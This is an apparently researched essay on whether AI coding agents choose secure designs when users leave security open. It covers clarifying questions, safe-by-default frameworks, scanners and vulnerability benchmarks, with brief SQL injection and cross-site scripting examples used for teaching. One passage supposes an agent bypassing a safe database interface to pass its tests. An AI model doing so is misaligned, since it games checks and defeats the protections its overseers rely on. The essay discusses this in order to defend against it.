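In another example with invented figures, the model has to choose how long a login to the file service lasts. It would guess 30 days, but there is a 10% chance that the owner has promised a client a 12-hour limit, and breaking that promise would cost $2,000. The expected cost of guessing is therefore $200. Reading the question, answering it and getting back to other work would take the owner 20 minutes, which costs $20 at $60 an hour, so the model should ask.

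For the path check, the model's guess is that downloads should stay inside the upload folder. There may be a 0.5% chance that this is wrong because the owner also keeps files on a second disk. The first failed download would reveal the mistake, and fixing it would cost about $100, so the expected cost of not asking is 50 cents, which is too little to justify a $20 question.

The cost of an interruption depends on timing. If the agent is working overnight and asking about the login would leave it idle until morning, at a cost of $400, the question is too expensive. The agent should then pick the option that is easier to undo, finish the job and report what it assumed. The shorter login is probably easier to undo, since users who dislike it will complain and the owner can extend it the same day.

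Asking several questions at once also costs less. If five choices each have an expected cost of $8, none justifies its own $20 interruption, but their combined $40 justifies one, provided that reading the whole list doesn't take much longer than reading a single question.

UT Austin's *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity*, a set of university course slides, has a simpler rule in which the agent points out the choices and humans approve any policy that callers of the code can see. Under this rule, a person decides the login question and the agent decides the path check. But visibility is only a rough guide, because the owner would want to know about version C's default key even though callers can't see it.

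Using the formula requires a model to estimate *q*, and experiments suggest that models are bad at this. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) removed information from tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software problems, and measured whether agents noticed the gap, asked useful questions and used the answers. Models struggled to tell the incomplete tasks from the complete ones. *ClarifyCodeBench and the Clarification Gap* (2026), which summarises another benchmark, reports that models good at writing code were not necessarily good at clarifying what to write. GPT-5's extra reasoning made its code more correct but barely improved its ability to spot ambiguity. Most models started coding too early, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.29 clarifications, so it usually asked nothing. Newer models may do better.

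Asking the user can help a lot when a system can identify what to ask about. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) had a model write several programs for the same request and ran them on the same inputs. If the outputs differed, the system treated the request as ambiguous and asked the user about it. When people answered the questions, GPT-4's pass rate on short Python problems rose from 70.96% to 80.80%.

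However, this method would miss many security choices. Versions A and B produce different outputs only if one of the inputs is an attack or comes from the wrong user, and a system that already tries those inputs has found the risk without the user's help.

OpenAI has not made asking a firm rule either. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" as a guideline in the 2025 Spec, which makes it a weak default that context can override. In an October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it.

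### Questions users cannot answer

Defenders of secure defaults reply that users cannot answer questions about risks they don't know exist. This is the most serious objection to relying on questions, and the experiments above don't resolve it. *Ambig-SWE* removes information from complete tasks, so each question has an answer in the original task, whereas a user who has never heard of path traversal has no such answer to give.

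The formula can include this. Let *r* be the chance that asking turns a wrong guess into a right one. Asking then pays only when

*r* × *q* × *W* > *I*.

An owner who remembers the promise to the client will nearly always correct the login limit, so *r* is close to 1 and the question is still worth about $200. If the owner has forgotten the promise and never thought about stolen cookies, *r* might be 5%, which makes the question worth $10, less than the $20 it costs. Asking could even do harm, because an owner who finds logging in annoying may reply that sessions should never expire, overriding the model's reasonable guess.

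Whether a user can answer a question depends heavily on how the model words it. An owner can answer "If someone steals a laptop, how long can the thief stay logged in?" without knowing how cookies work, because it describes a consequence, while "Should I resolve the path before checking its prefix?" is useless to most people. But the model has to notice a risk before it can ask about the consequences, and by then it usually knows enough to choose a sensible default. Questions are most useful for things the model cannot work out, such as how sensitive the files are or what the company has promised its clients.

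The person typing the request may also be the wrong one to ask. In many companies a security team decides how long a login lasts, and the programmer has no authority to change that. If the programmer says "30 days is fine," the agent may still not have permission. It should first look for a written policy in the repository. If there is none, it should state the session limit in its summary of the change so that a reviewer can send it to the right team.

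## The case for settling the choice in frameworks, languages and tools

The first two positions make either the model or the user responsible for an open choice. In the third, neither is responsible, because the system around the program can remove the unsafe option. Suppose the file service could open files only through a function called `open_upload`, which resolves the path and refuses anything outside the upload folder. Whoever wrote the download endpoint would get version B's path check without thinking about it.

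The fullest statement of this view is *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025), from Google. It traces many serious vulnerabilities to what Kern calls risky operations, which are safe only under a condition that the programmer has to remember. For example, sending a query to a database is safe only if no stranger wrote part of the query. In a large program, the condition may depend on code in a distant file that somebody else maintains, so even careful programmers get it wrong. Kern would allow risky operations only inside safe abstractions, which are small modules that guarantee the condition regardless of what code calls them. Experts review those modules, and automatic checks keep risky operations out of the rest of the program.

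### A query that cannot contain a stranger's text

Suppose the file service has a search box. Most databases take queries in a language called SQL, and there are two common ways to put the user's text into a query.

```python
# Joins the user's text to the query
db.query("SELECT name FROM files WHERE owner = 7 AND name = '" + text + "'")

# Sends the user's text separately
db.query("SELECT name FROM files WHERE owner = 7 AND name = ?", text)
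```

If user 7 searches for `' OR '1'='1`, the first version sends the database the condition `owner = 7 AND name = '' OR '1'='1'`. Since 1 equals 1, every row satisfies it, and user 7 sees the names of everyone's files. This attack is called SQL injection. In the second version, the question mark is a placeholder, so the database treats the search text only as a value, looks for a file with that name and finds none.

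Both versions pass an ordinary search test, so a programmer or model can use either. Google's interface leaves only the second:

1. The database function accepts a query only if it has a special type, `TrustedSqlString`. Ordinary text carries no record of where it came from, so the function could not otherwise tell a safe query from a dangerous one.
2. Programs build a `TrustedSqlString` from trusted pieces, mainly text that is fixed in the source code. The builder has no method for adding anything else.
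3. The compiler rejects a program that passes ordinary text to the database function. A separate check blocks direct use of the old interface, except in modules that security experts have approved.

Kern recommends that the error message name the safe alternative. That should suit coding agents, because an agent that compiles its own code can read the message and fix the query before a person sees it.

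### Pages that escape by default

Cross-site scripting is a similar attack on web pages. Suppose someone shares a file named `<script>steal()</script>`. In HTML, the language of web pages, angle brackets mark instructions to the browser. If the service copies the name into a page unchanged, the script will run in the browser of anyone who opens the page and can act with that person's login.

A template engine fills values into a prepared page. If it escapes by default, it replaces `<` with `&lt;`, which the browser displays as an angle bracket but does not treat as an instruction. The programmer must take an extra step to insert raw HTML. Escaping by default prevents most cross-site scripting but not all. If users can supply the address of a link, an attacker can enter `javascript:steal()`, which contains no angle brackets and still runs when somebody clicks the link. Google therefore uses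 engines that account for where on the page a value will appear, as Kern's earlier article *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* describes.

According to that article, Google used to find tens of cross-site scripting flaws a year in each large application such as Gmail. Kern now reports an average of less than one a year across hundreds of applications combined, and no SQL injection for more than a decade in applications that use the safe database interface. These are Google's figures for its own products and include only reported flaws, but people looking less hard is unlikely to explain a fall this large.

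Coding agents seem to benefit too. The security company Tenzai had five agents each build three web applications from prompts that did not mention security. It found no exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting in any of the 15, according to its talk summary for AppSec Day Israel (2026). The agents consistently used placeholders in their queries. They often failed to clean up users' text, but the frameworks made it harmless. The result is more believable because Tenzai sells a hacking agent and so has a commercial interest in finding flaws.

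### Languages that rule out memory errors

A programming language can remove an unsafe option from nearly every program written in it. If a C program tries to read item 50 of a 42-item list, it may get whatever is in that part of memory, such as another user's password. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Go and Java check the position first and report an error. They also prevent a program from using memory it has already released. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), which accompanied a joint guide with the NSA, calls these languages the most comprehensive protection against such flaws.

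The best figures come from Android, where memory errors made up 76% of vulnerabilities in 2019, around the time its developers began to favour memory-safe languages for new code. In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025) puts the share below 20% in 2025. He estimates 0.2 memory vulnerabilities per million lines of Rust, against about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The Rust estimate rests on a single flaw, fixed before release, in roughly 5 million lines, and people have had much longer to find flaws in the older code. But even if the true figure for Rust were 50 times higher, it would be a hundredth of the figure for C and C++.

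The safer option also seems to save work. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and developers undid medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Some risk remains because about 4% of Android's Rust code is in `unsafe` blocks, which allow risky operations that an operating system needs, and the one near miss came from such code.

### The same prompts on two frameworks

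In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) tested how much the surrounding system matters when an agent writes a whole application. They ran the test in April 2026 for their research firm, Amplifying, which offers similar analyses to makers of developer tools. They used Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both since superseded.

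Each agent received six prompts in sequence and built on its earlier code. The prompts covered:

- registration and login
- file uploads and downloads
- search
- administrator functions
- signed messages from an outside service, and sharing
- settings for live use

The prompts described the features in detail, down to a 50 MB limit on uploads, but left open choices such as how to store passwords. Each agent built the application three times on FastAPI, a Python framework, and three times on Next.js, a JavaScript framework, for 12 sessions in all. Ong and Vikati then ran 33 exploit tests against each finished application. Of these, 25 checked requirements in the prompts and eight checked protections the prompts did not request.

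| Average share of tests passed | FastAPI | Next.js |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, stated requirements | 96% | 73% |
| Codex, stated requirements | 92% | 75% |
| Claude Code, unrequested protections | 37.5% | 46% |
| Codex, unrequested protections | 37.5% | 42% |

The framework affected results on stated requirements far more than the choice of agent did. FastAPI has built-in code to control which other websites may use the service and to check incoming data against a declared format. On Next.js, the agents had to write or configure these parts themselves, and results ranged from 60% to 92% for Claude Code and from 56% to 88% for Codex. Two of Claude Code's three Next.js applications accepted `.exe` files, although the prompt allowed only `.csv` and `.json`.

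Ong and Vikati estimate that FastAPI's built-in features explain about half of Claude Code's 23-point gap. Leaving out six tests that are easier on FastAPI shrinks the gap to about 12 points, and they attribute this remainder to weaker code from the agents. The estimate is rough because it comes from two projects with three runs per agent on each. Codex's gap was also smaller, at 17 points. All six Next.js applications failed the study's basic functional check, so some of the gap may come from broken features instead of insecure ones.

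The headline scores are also weak evidence about open choices, because the prompts had already specified what those 25 tests checked. On the eight tests of unrequested protections, FastAPI gave no advantage. Every application on either framework blocked path traversal and avoided revealing which email addresses had accounts. None sent any of three standard security headers, which tell a browser, for example, not to let other sites display the page inside their own. None slowed down an attacker after 20 rapid failed logins, but Ong and Vikati point out that companies often limit logins at a gateway in front of the application, so a missing limit is not always a flaw. Nine of the 12 applications accepted "a" as a password, which is harder to excuse, and the three that rejected it all used Next.js.

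The agents also kept a less safe default. FastAPI automatically publishes a description of every endpoint, and both agents left it public when asked to prepare the application for live use. This suggests that changing a framework's defaults could be very effective. If FastAPI had limited failed logins by default, the agents would probably have kept that limit too.

Some of the agents' choices had no clearly better answer. A service should store each password as a hash, a scrambled form that is slow to compute, so that a thief who steals the database needs much longer to guess the passwords. Claude Code hashed passwords with bcrypt, from an outside package, in all six of its sessions. Codex used PBKDF2 in Python and scrypt in JavaScript, which both come with the language's standard tools. Ong and Vikati consider both choices sound. Many reviewers would prefer bcrypt to PBKDF2, but an outside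 package gives attackers another way to attack the service. On 31 March 2026, for example, someone hijacked the account of the lead maintainer of axios, a JavaScript package with about 83 million weekly downloads, and published versions containing malware. Neither choice is safer against every attack, so a team can reasonably build either one into its framework.

In two sessions Codex wrote its own code for login tokens, which made its use of standard tools harder to defend. The Python version did not check which signing algorithm a token specified, and it compared signatures in a way that could in theory leak information through timing. A well-tested library would have handled both problems.

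### Scanning and repairing after generation

If the framework leaves an unsafe option available, a tool can look for it after the model has written the code. A static scanner reads the source code without running it and reports suspicious lines. The system passes each report to the model, which rewrites the code. The system then runs the scanner and the functional tests again, and repeats this cycle until the scanner finds nothing or the system reaches a limit.

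GitHub's Copilot coding agent runs the project's tests and several security tools, then tries to fix any problems before it asks for review. The checks are free and on by default, though project administrators can turn them off (GitHub, *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools*, 2026). In June 2026, GitHub extended the security checks to Claude and Codex agents (GitHub, *Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026).

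Scan-and-repair is an alternative to training that works with any model and needs no access to its weights. A team can add a rule for a new kind of flaw the same day the flaw is discovered. But the model may keep making the same mistakes, so they have to be found and fixed again in every new program.

Sriram, Pandita and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM-Assisted Secure Code Generation through Retrieval-Augmented-Generation and Multi-Tool Feedback*, report large gains from a feedback loop that combined compiler errors, the scanner CodeQL and a tool that explores a program's possible paths. For CodeLlama-7B, a small and now old model, the rate of critical security defects fell from 58.55% to 22.19%. But *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of such methods, finds that security gains are mostly small and are measured with scanners that make many mistakes. Studies often don't report whether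 the repaired programs still work, and some that do report it show a decline. One system, AutoSafeCoder, is described in its abstract as having "no compromise in functionality", but fewer programs passed their tests in the paper's own results.

Repeated repair can also require far more output, up to 24.1 times the usual amount in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026). The paper's alternative method interrupts the model when the scanner raises an alert, returns to an earlier point in the code and inserts the finding there. This took 0.9 to 1.9 times the usual output and worked best when the fix affected a small part of the code. But when an alert contradicted the task, models tended to follow the alert and break the program. Suppose the file service must produce checksums in an outdated format because a customer's old machines accept nothing else. A scanner may flag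 the format as weak, and if the model replaces it, the service will stop working for that customer.

Scanners are also bad at detecting missing code. In the Amplifying study, static scanners and dependency checkers reported nothing in any of the 12 sessions, even though none of the applications limited logins. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes similar results from DryRun, a company that promotes its own scanner. Many of the flaws DryRun found in agents' code involved logic and permissions. Tools that search for known bad patterns don't check for problems such as a login check that the program contains but never turns on.

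### Choices that remain

A library can supply version B's path check because nearly every service needs the same one. It can't supply the whole ownership check, because a file may belong to one person, a team or anyone with the link, and the library can't determine which. A framework can block any endpoint that has no access rule, which would at least expose the omission, but somebody still has to write the right rule. Tenzai's agents handled basic permissions reasonably well but struggled with this work as the rules became more complex, even with detailed guidance. According to SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested*, all but one of the agents also let a shop's customers order negative quantities, which the prompt had not ruled out.

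Frameworks and platforms with built-in security features don't prevent such mistakes. *When AI Takes the Wheel* (2025) had models write Chrome extensions, which must follow the browser's rules. Even advanced models introduced vulnerabilities in 18 to 50% of the scenarios.

A model can also get around a safe interface. Kern describes how a programmer could defeat `TrustedSqlString` by keeping a table of every character as fixed text and rebuilding a stranger's input from it, one character at a time. He considers this very unlikely from trusted developers and designed the method to prevent honest mistakes, not sabotage. It is uncertain whether coding agents can be trusted in the same way. An agent under pressure to pass its tests might decide that a small workaround will do, much as Wang and Zhang's agent judged its merge "likely acceptable". The protection is also weaker in languages such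 as Python, where private data is often private only by convention. A team can reduce the risk by blocking the known ways around the interface and not letting the agent change the list of approved exceptions.

In an established project, the framework is already chosen, and the agent should normally keep to it. But a user who asks for "a website where my clients can upload files" has left the framework, language and database open. OpenSourceMalware's *security anti patterns caused by ai coding tools* observes that platforms that build whole applications make such decisions much as a senior engineer would, but aim for a working demo in as few steps as possible. Whether these users get a framework's protections depends on the model's default choice, which training could change.

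## How often models write vulnerable code when nobody mentions security

Published estimates of how often models write vulnerable code vary widely. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, cite one study that found exploitable flaws in at least 11% of 2,500 PHP websites written by GPT-4, and another in which manual inspection found flaws in 74% of a set of programs from GitHub Copilot. Both figures could be right, because researchers choose different tasks, write different prompts, detect flaws in different ways and divide by different totals.

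### What the rate is a share of

Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 90 pass the functional tests and 30 of those 90 also pass the security tests. The correct-and-secure rate is the share of all programs that pass both, or 30 / 100 = 30%. The secure share of correct programs excludes the ten that don't work, so it is 30 / 90 = 33%. The other 60 working programs are vulnerable, which is 67% of the working programs and 60% of all programs.

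A study without functional tests would get yet another figure, because it would count some broken programs as secure. These programs do nothing an attacker could exploit. If that is true of eight of the ten broken programs, the study would count 38 of the 100 programs as secure.

The choice matters most in comparisons over time. Suppose an older model wrote only 50 working programs on the same test, 15 of them secure.

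| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-and-secure rate | 15% | 30% |
| Secure share of correct programs | 30% | 33% |
| Working but vulnerable, as a share of all programs | 35% | 60% |

Depending on the measure, security doubled, hardly changed, or fell further behind correctness. For someone who throws away broken programs and keeps the rest, the secure share is the best guide to the risk. But a model can get a high secure share by solving only easy tasks, so the correct-and-secure rate is useful too. The gap in the last row is a poor measure of safety by itself, because it can widen just because more programs work.

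### Veracode's 80 tasks

The longest record comes from Veracode, a company that sells code scanners. Since July 2025 it has repeatedly tested new models on a set of 80 tasks (*GenAI Code Security Report*, 2026). Each task is a function in Java, JavaScript, C# or Python with part of the code removed and a comment explaining what the missing part should do. Each gap has at least one secure solution and at least one insecure one. The model receives only the code and an instruction to complete it.

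The tasks are split equally between SQL injection, cross-site scripting, weak cryptography and log injection. In log injection, an attacker forges an entry in a program's record of events. For example, if a program writes each login name on a new line of its log, an attacker could enter a name containing a line break followed by "payment approved".

Veracode runs its static scanner on the functions that compile, which is nearly all of them for recent models, but doesn't test whether they work. In a small sample checked by hand, secure but useless code was extremely rare, so the lack of functional tests probably doesn't distort the results much.

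In July 2025, Veracode reported flaws in 45% of cases across more than 100 models. A year later, the figure was 44% for 11 recent models. In October 2026, Veracode (2026) announced its "first meaningful gain", with an average pass rate of 62%, so 38% of tasks had a flaw. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest pass rate, at 73%.

The announcement compares that score with a previous high of 68%, but Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini in October 2025. If the test still has 80 tasks, each task is worth 1.25 percentage points, so the best score has barely moved in a year even though the average has risen.

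In *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (2026), Vonk compared the October results with earlier ones and found them inconsistent. The table shows pass rates for each flaw, and its earliest column comes from Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026).

| Flaw | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
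| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |

The 62% matches the average of the 18 models' individual scores, but the four October rates average 50.4%. Vonk also points out that the July test covered 11 models and the October test 18, so part of the rise may come from the different selection of models.

The headline and the breakdowns most likely differ because the headline covers only the newest models, while the breakdowns pool every model since 2023. The July report supports this. Its 11 individual scores average 56%, the same as the headline figure, but it gives averages of 51% for models specialised in coding and 52% for all others. An overall average can't be higher than both group averages, so the breakdown must cover different models.

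If that is right, the table greatly understates recent progress on cross-site scripting. Veracode had tested more than 150 models by spring 2026. Suppose 160 models lie behind July's 15.4% and October added 18 more. To lift the pooled average to 18%, the new models must have averaged about

(178 × 18% − 160 × 15.4%) / 18 ≈ 41%.

The same calculation gives about 14% for log injection and 94% for each of the other two flaws. These four estimates average 61%, close to the headline figure of 62%. They are rough, since rounding alone could move the 41% by five points either way. But they fit the published figures much better than an 18% rate of avoiding cross-site scripting in new models.

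Log injection seems to be the flaw on which models have made almost no progress. Veracode attributes the low scores on log injection and cross-site scripting to an architectural limitation. A model given one function can't tell whether a variable contains untrusted text, because the text may have entered the program several files away. This reasonably explains some cross-site scripting failures, since escaping text that another function has already escaped puts stray symbols on the page. It explains log injection failures less well. Removing line breaks from everything written to a log has almost no downside, so a model could do it by default without knowing where the text came from.

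Pass rates also vary by programming language. In July, the average was 30% in Java and between 57% and 63% in the other three. Veracode suspects that models learned from millions of lines of old Java written before modern security frameworks existed, though it hasn't tested this.

Veracode benefits commercially from high failure rates, and it chose both the tasks and the scanner, but it publishes its method, and its October announcement reported good news. The bigger limitation is that the headline figure gives four flaws equal weight. If half the tasks had been about SQL injection, the same models would look much safer.

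### Tests that attack the program

Santos de Moura and colleagues used exploit tests instead of a scanner. They took their tasks from Peng and colleagues' CWEVAL benchmark, which covers 31 kinds of flaw. Each prompt contains a function's signature, a comment describing what it should do and the libraries it may use. The team tested 32 models from seven developers, including three generations of each developer's models, and collected 100 answers per task from every model. They recorded whether each of the 380,800 resulting programs worked and whether an attack on it succeeded.

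Among the newest flagship models in the study, the share of all programs that worked but were vulnerable ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study didn't include Anthropic's models, and OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

Google's results are a real example of the denominator problem. About 31% of the programs from Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in 2024, worked but were vulnerable, compared with 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is not a statistically significant difference. But the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, so the share of working programs that were secure rose from about 55% to 70%. Someone who kept only working programs would therefore have been noticeably safer with the newer model.

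Santos de Moura and colleagues confirm Veracode's finding on log injection with a different detector. Nearly all working programs for those tasks were vulnerable, whichever developer's model wrote them. Results varied much more on cross-site scripting, where none of the working programs from OpenAI's flagship were vulnerable, while all of those from Alibaba's Qwen models were. OpenAI's result shows that models can learn to write the safe version without being asked, but the tasks are short functions, so it doesn't prove that a model can track untrusted input through a large application.

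Results for path traversal, the flaw in version A of the download endpoint, also varied by developer. OpenAI's and DeepSeek's flagship models improved greatly, but at least half of the working programs from each of the other developers' newest models were vulnerable.

### Rebuilding features that once had a flaw

In July 2026 Ilya Kabanov, who runs the research organisation The Weather Report, published far worse results. He tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two of Google's Gemini models, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash, each inside its developer's own coding agent. The security company Checkmarx paid for the study, but Kabanov controlled its design and conclusions. He used two existing benchmarks, CyberSecEval for short pieces of code and SusVibes for work in real projects.

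SusVibes tests coding agents on 200 features from large open-source projects. Each feature once contained a vulnerability that people later fixed. The agent builds the feature, and the test checks whether its code includes the protection that the human fix added. Checkmarx's *Zombie CVEs* gives the example of Starlette, a popular Python web framework whose developers fixed a path traversal flaw in 2023. An agent that rebuilt the same feature in 2026 reintroduced the flaw.

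The agents' answers worked 83% to 95% of the time, but only 24% to 36% both worked and avoided the flaw. Lagonsin (2026) also reports these figures in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*. Checkmarx defines the second range inconsistently. *Zombie CVEs* presents it as a share of all answers, while *Capability Without Security* presents it as the share of working code that is secure.

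*Zombie CVEs* also puts the vulnerable share of working answers at 65% to 75%, which can't be true of the best model. If 36% of its answers worked and were secure, then even if 95% passed the functional tests, the secure share of working answers would be 36 / 95 = 38%, leaving 62% vulnerable. The error is small, but a reader who saw only one of these pages could easily compare the wrong figures with another study's.

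Checkmarx argues that AI output is becoming less safe as models improve. In the Claude series, the gap between the share of answers that worked and the share that were also secure grew from 38 to 63 percentage points in one generation. But earlier results on the same benchmark suggest that working programs have not become less likely to be secure. In Zhao (2025), the agent with the most working answers succeeded on 57% of tasks, but its answers were both working and secure on only 11.8%, so about 21% of its working programs were secure. Kabanov's agents at least doubled that 11.8% rate, and at least 25% (24 / 95) of their working programs were secure.

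So working answers were, if anything, slightly safer than before. Checkmarx still has a point, because people generally release only programs that work, and an agent that fails less often writes more vulnerable programs that work.

A one-line reminder to follow good security practice raised the share of answers that were both working and secure by only 1 to 8 percentage points. Asking the agent to write a threat model first brought that share to 43–49%, and adding a security review afterwards brought it to 47–56%. The sources disagree about how much more computation the full procedure takes. Checkmarx puts it at about 2.5 times the tokens of writing the code alone, while Lagonsin reports four to five times the computation.

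### One model, three results

Gemini 3.1 Pro took part in all three studies, so its scores show how much the choice of test matters.

| Tasks | How researchers detected flaws | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 119 short functions covering 31 flaws | Exploit tests | 66% worked and were secure |
| 80 incomplete functions covering 4 flaws | Static scanner | Between 50% and 62% had no detected flaw |
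| 200 features in real projects | Check for the flaw that people had fixed | Between 24% and 36% worked and were secure |

The third result comes from an agent and the others from the model alone, but the difference is more likely due to the tasks than to the agent. Checkmarx notes that the natural way to build the feature in each SusVibes task is vulnerable, so the rate on ordinary code is probably lower. The original human programmers also introduced a vulnerability in every one of these features the first time.

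The measured rate of vulnerable code can depend as much on the detector as on the tasks. In the Copilot study behind the 74% figure, the static scanner CodeQL found the targeted flaw in only 18% of the same programs. Scanners can also report flaws that aren't there, so switching to a scanner doesn't always lower the rate.

Tests also differ in how much code they count as one program. An application may contain dozens of open choices, and one bad choice is enough to let an attacker in. If a model chooses badly 10% of the time and an application has 20 independent choices, the chance that all 20 are safe is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The same model would fail 10% of the time in a test of single functions and about 88% of the time in a test of whole applications. BaxBench has models write complete server applications, then attacks the ones that pass its functional tests. According to Santos de Moura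 and colleagues, the attacks succeed against around half of them.

The software around a model may also change how often it writes vulnerable code. IOActive's *The Security Gap in AI Generated Code* (2026) treats this as a separate question and benchmarks 27 AI systems, 23 of them base models.

None of these sets of tasks is a random sample of what people ask models to write, which is the main reason a 38% failure rate on a test doesn't mean that 38% of AI-written code is vulnerable. Researchers pick tasks in which an insecure answer is possible, but many ordinary requests, such as adding up a column of numbers, don't involve a security choice. If one request in ten involved a choice like those in Veracode's test, and models chose badly 38% of the time, about 4% of the code they wrote would contain one of these flaws. One in ten is an invented figure, and nobody seems to have measured the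 true one.

### Comparison with human programmers

A high failure rate might also reflect how hard secure programming is for anyone. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared models with people on 787,562 functions from public projects in Python, Java and C. Three models each wrote new versions from the functions' signatures and documentation, and a static scanner checked these and the originals for security problems.

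In Python and Java, the models' code had more security findings than the human code, and more severe ones. In C, where programmers manage memory themselves, human code had more of the severe findings. The models' functions were about half as long, so longer code doesn't explain their higher rates in Python and Java. But these models, which included GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, were weak by current standards.

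Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 of the tasks. The scanner flagged 30.2% of the model's functions and 22.7% of the human-written ones. This comparison favors the human code, because the team had picked tasks on which earlier models' code had problems, and models tend to share weaknesses. The human programmers also knew the rest of their project, and they or their colleagues may have corrected the code before the researchers collected it.

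The results suggest that models did somewhat worse than the people who wrote public code, at least in Python and Java, but not several times worse. Public code is a modest standard. A better comparison would give current models and professional programmers the same new tasks, project information and time to review their work.

### Flaws in released software

Benchmarks can't measure how many of these flaws reach users, since people may find them in review or never release the program. Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar takes flaws from the CVE list, a public numbered list of known vulnerabilities in released software, and traces them to AI coding tools. It had traced 74 flaws to these tools by 20 March 2026, according to *VibeGuard* (2026).

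This shows that AI-written flaws do get into released software, but we can't calculate a rate from the count of 74 without knowing how much released code came from AI tools and how much of that code anyone had examined. The count is probably too low, because a lot of AI-written code isn't labeled. It may also rise quickly even if models become safer, because people are using them to write more code. Veracode estimates that AI writes about half of all new code in teams that have adopted these tools.

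Improta and colleagues cite a large study of AI-written changes in public projects. The changes routinely introduced problems, including security flaws, and developers never fixed a substantial fraction of these problems. The study is better evidence than a count of known vulnerabilities because it starts from the code rather than from flaws people had already found.

Surveys are less useful. A Checkmarx survey of 2,350 security managers and developers found that organisations where AI writes more than 80% of the code release vulnerable code at 3.4 times the rate of those where it writes 20% or less. But organisations that rely heavily on AI may also be younger, release software faster or employ fewer security staff, any of which could explain part of the difference. Respondents also may not know how often their organisations release vulnerable code.

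### The trend since 2021

In 2021, researchers found vulnerabilities in about 40% of 1,689 programs that GitHub Copilot had written for security-sensitive tasks. Veracode's 38% five years later can't be compared with that figure because the tasks were different. *From Model to Breach* (2025) tested models from different years on the same benchmark, which grew out of the Copilot study, and found that the security of code from open-weight models had hardly changed in three years.

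More recent results are better. In the study by Santos de Moura and colleagues, all five developers of open-weight models had improved by their newest generation, and all of those models came out after *From Model to Breach*. The rise in Veracode's average also came in the second half of 2026. Neither study found steady progress, though. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse than GPT-5, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than its predecessor on most of the flaws the team examined closely.

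Some of these setbacks happened because newer models wrote more ambitious code. In one task, a function searches a text for a pattern supplied by the caller. Earlier models wrote a plain text search. The newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the pattern as a regular expression, a small language for describing text. This makes the search more powerful, but it also lets an attacker supply a pattern and a text that together keep the program busy for a very long time. The specification hadn't asked for this feature, and the functional tests didn't penalize it.

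Model developers could make the trend much clearer by testing every new model on the same tasks and publishing the results. *From Model to Breach* found in 2025 that they routinely reported how often their models' code worked but almost never reported security benchmarks for it. As a result, much of the public evidence comes from companies that sell security tools.

When a task has an obvious insecure solution and nobody mentions security, current models still choose it often. The rate ranges from roughly one in eight for the best model on short functions to well over half on features where human programmers once made security mistakes. The newest models generally do better than those of 2024, but the improvement varies by flaw and can reverse from one version to the next. The rate for everyday requests is unknown but probably lower.

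## Whether models know safer designs than the ones they write

A model may write version A of the download endpoint because it never learned that a path can lead outside its folder, or it may have learned this and not applied it. In the first case, training has to teach the attack and how to prevent it, and probably has to do the same for many other flaws. In the second, training only has to get the model to apply what it already knows, which may take far fewer examples.

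Researchers can't look up what a model knows, so they infer it from behaviour. One useful test is to change the prompt without describing the safer design. If adding "please write secure code" is enough to make the model produce that design, the model already knew how to write it.

### Copying the code next door

In the ETH Zurich study *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the same tasks in repositories that differed only in how secure the surrounding code was.

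In the first experiment, the agent built a web service in a folder beside up to five finished services. The 96 tasks covered 24 services, each in four web frameworks. The neighbouring services were unrelated to the new one, and the prompt didn't mention them. The team made a secure and an insecure version of each neighbour, both fully working, and also ran every task with no neighbours. They then ran functional tests and exploit tests on the new service.

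In the second experiment, the agent filled in missing code in one of five real C and C++ projects, such as the video software FFmpeg. Programmers had once made a memory error where the code was missing, and each project contained similar code elsewhere. For each of the 20 tasks, the team prepared two copies of the project, one where the similar code was secure and one where it wasn't. An answer passed if the project compiled and didn't crash on an input known to trigger the original error.

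| | Web services | C and C++ projects |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | The same three, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra |
| Insecure neighbours compared with none | 3.4 points worse | Not measured |
| Secure neighbours compared with none | 4.4 points better | Not measured |
| Secure compared with insecure neighbours | 7.8 points | 35.4 points |

These are average differences in the correct-and-secure rate. The study's summary presents 3.4 and 35.4 together, but they measure different things, and the figure comparable to 35.4 is 7.8. The effect is probably larger in the C and C++ projects because the agent has to read the surrounding code to fill the gap, while it could build a web service without opening the neighbouring folders.

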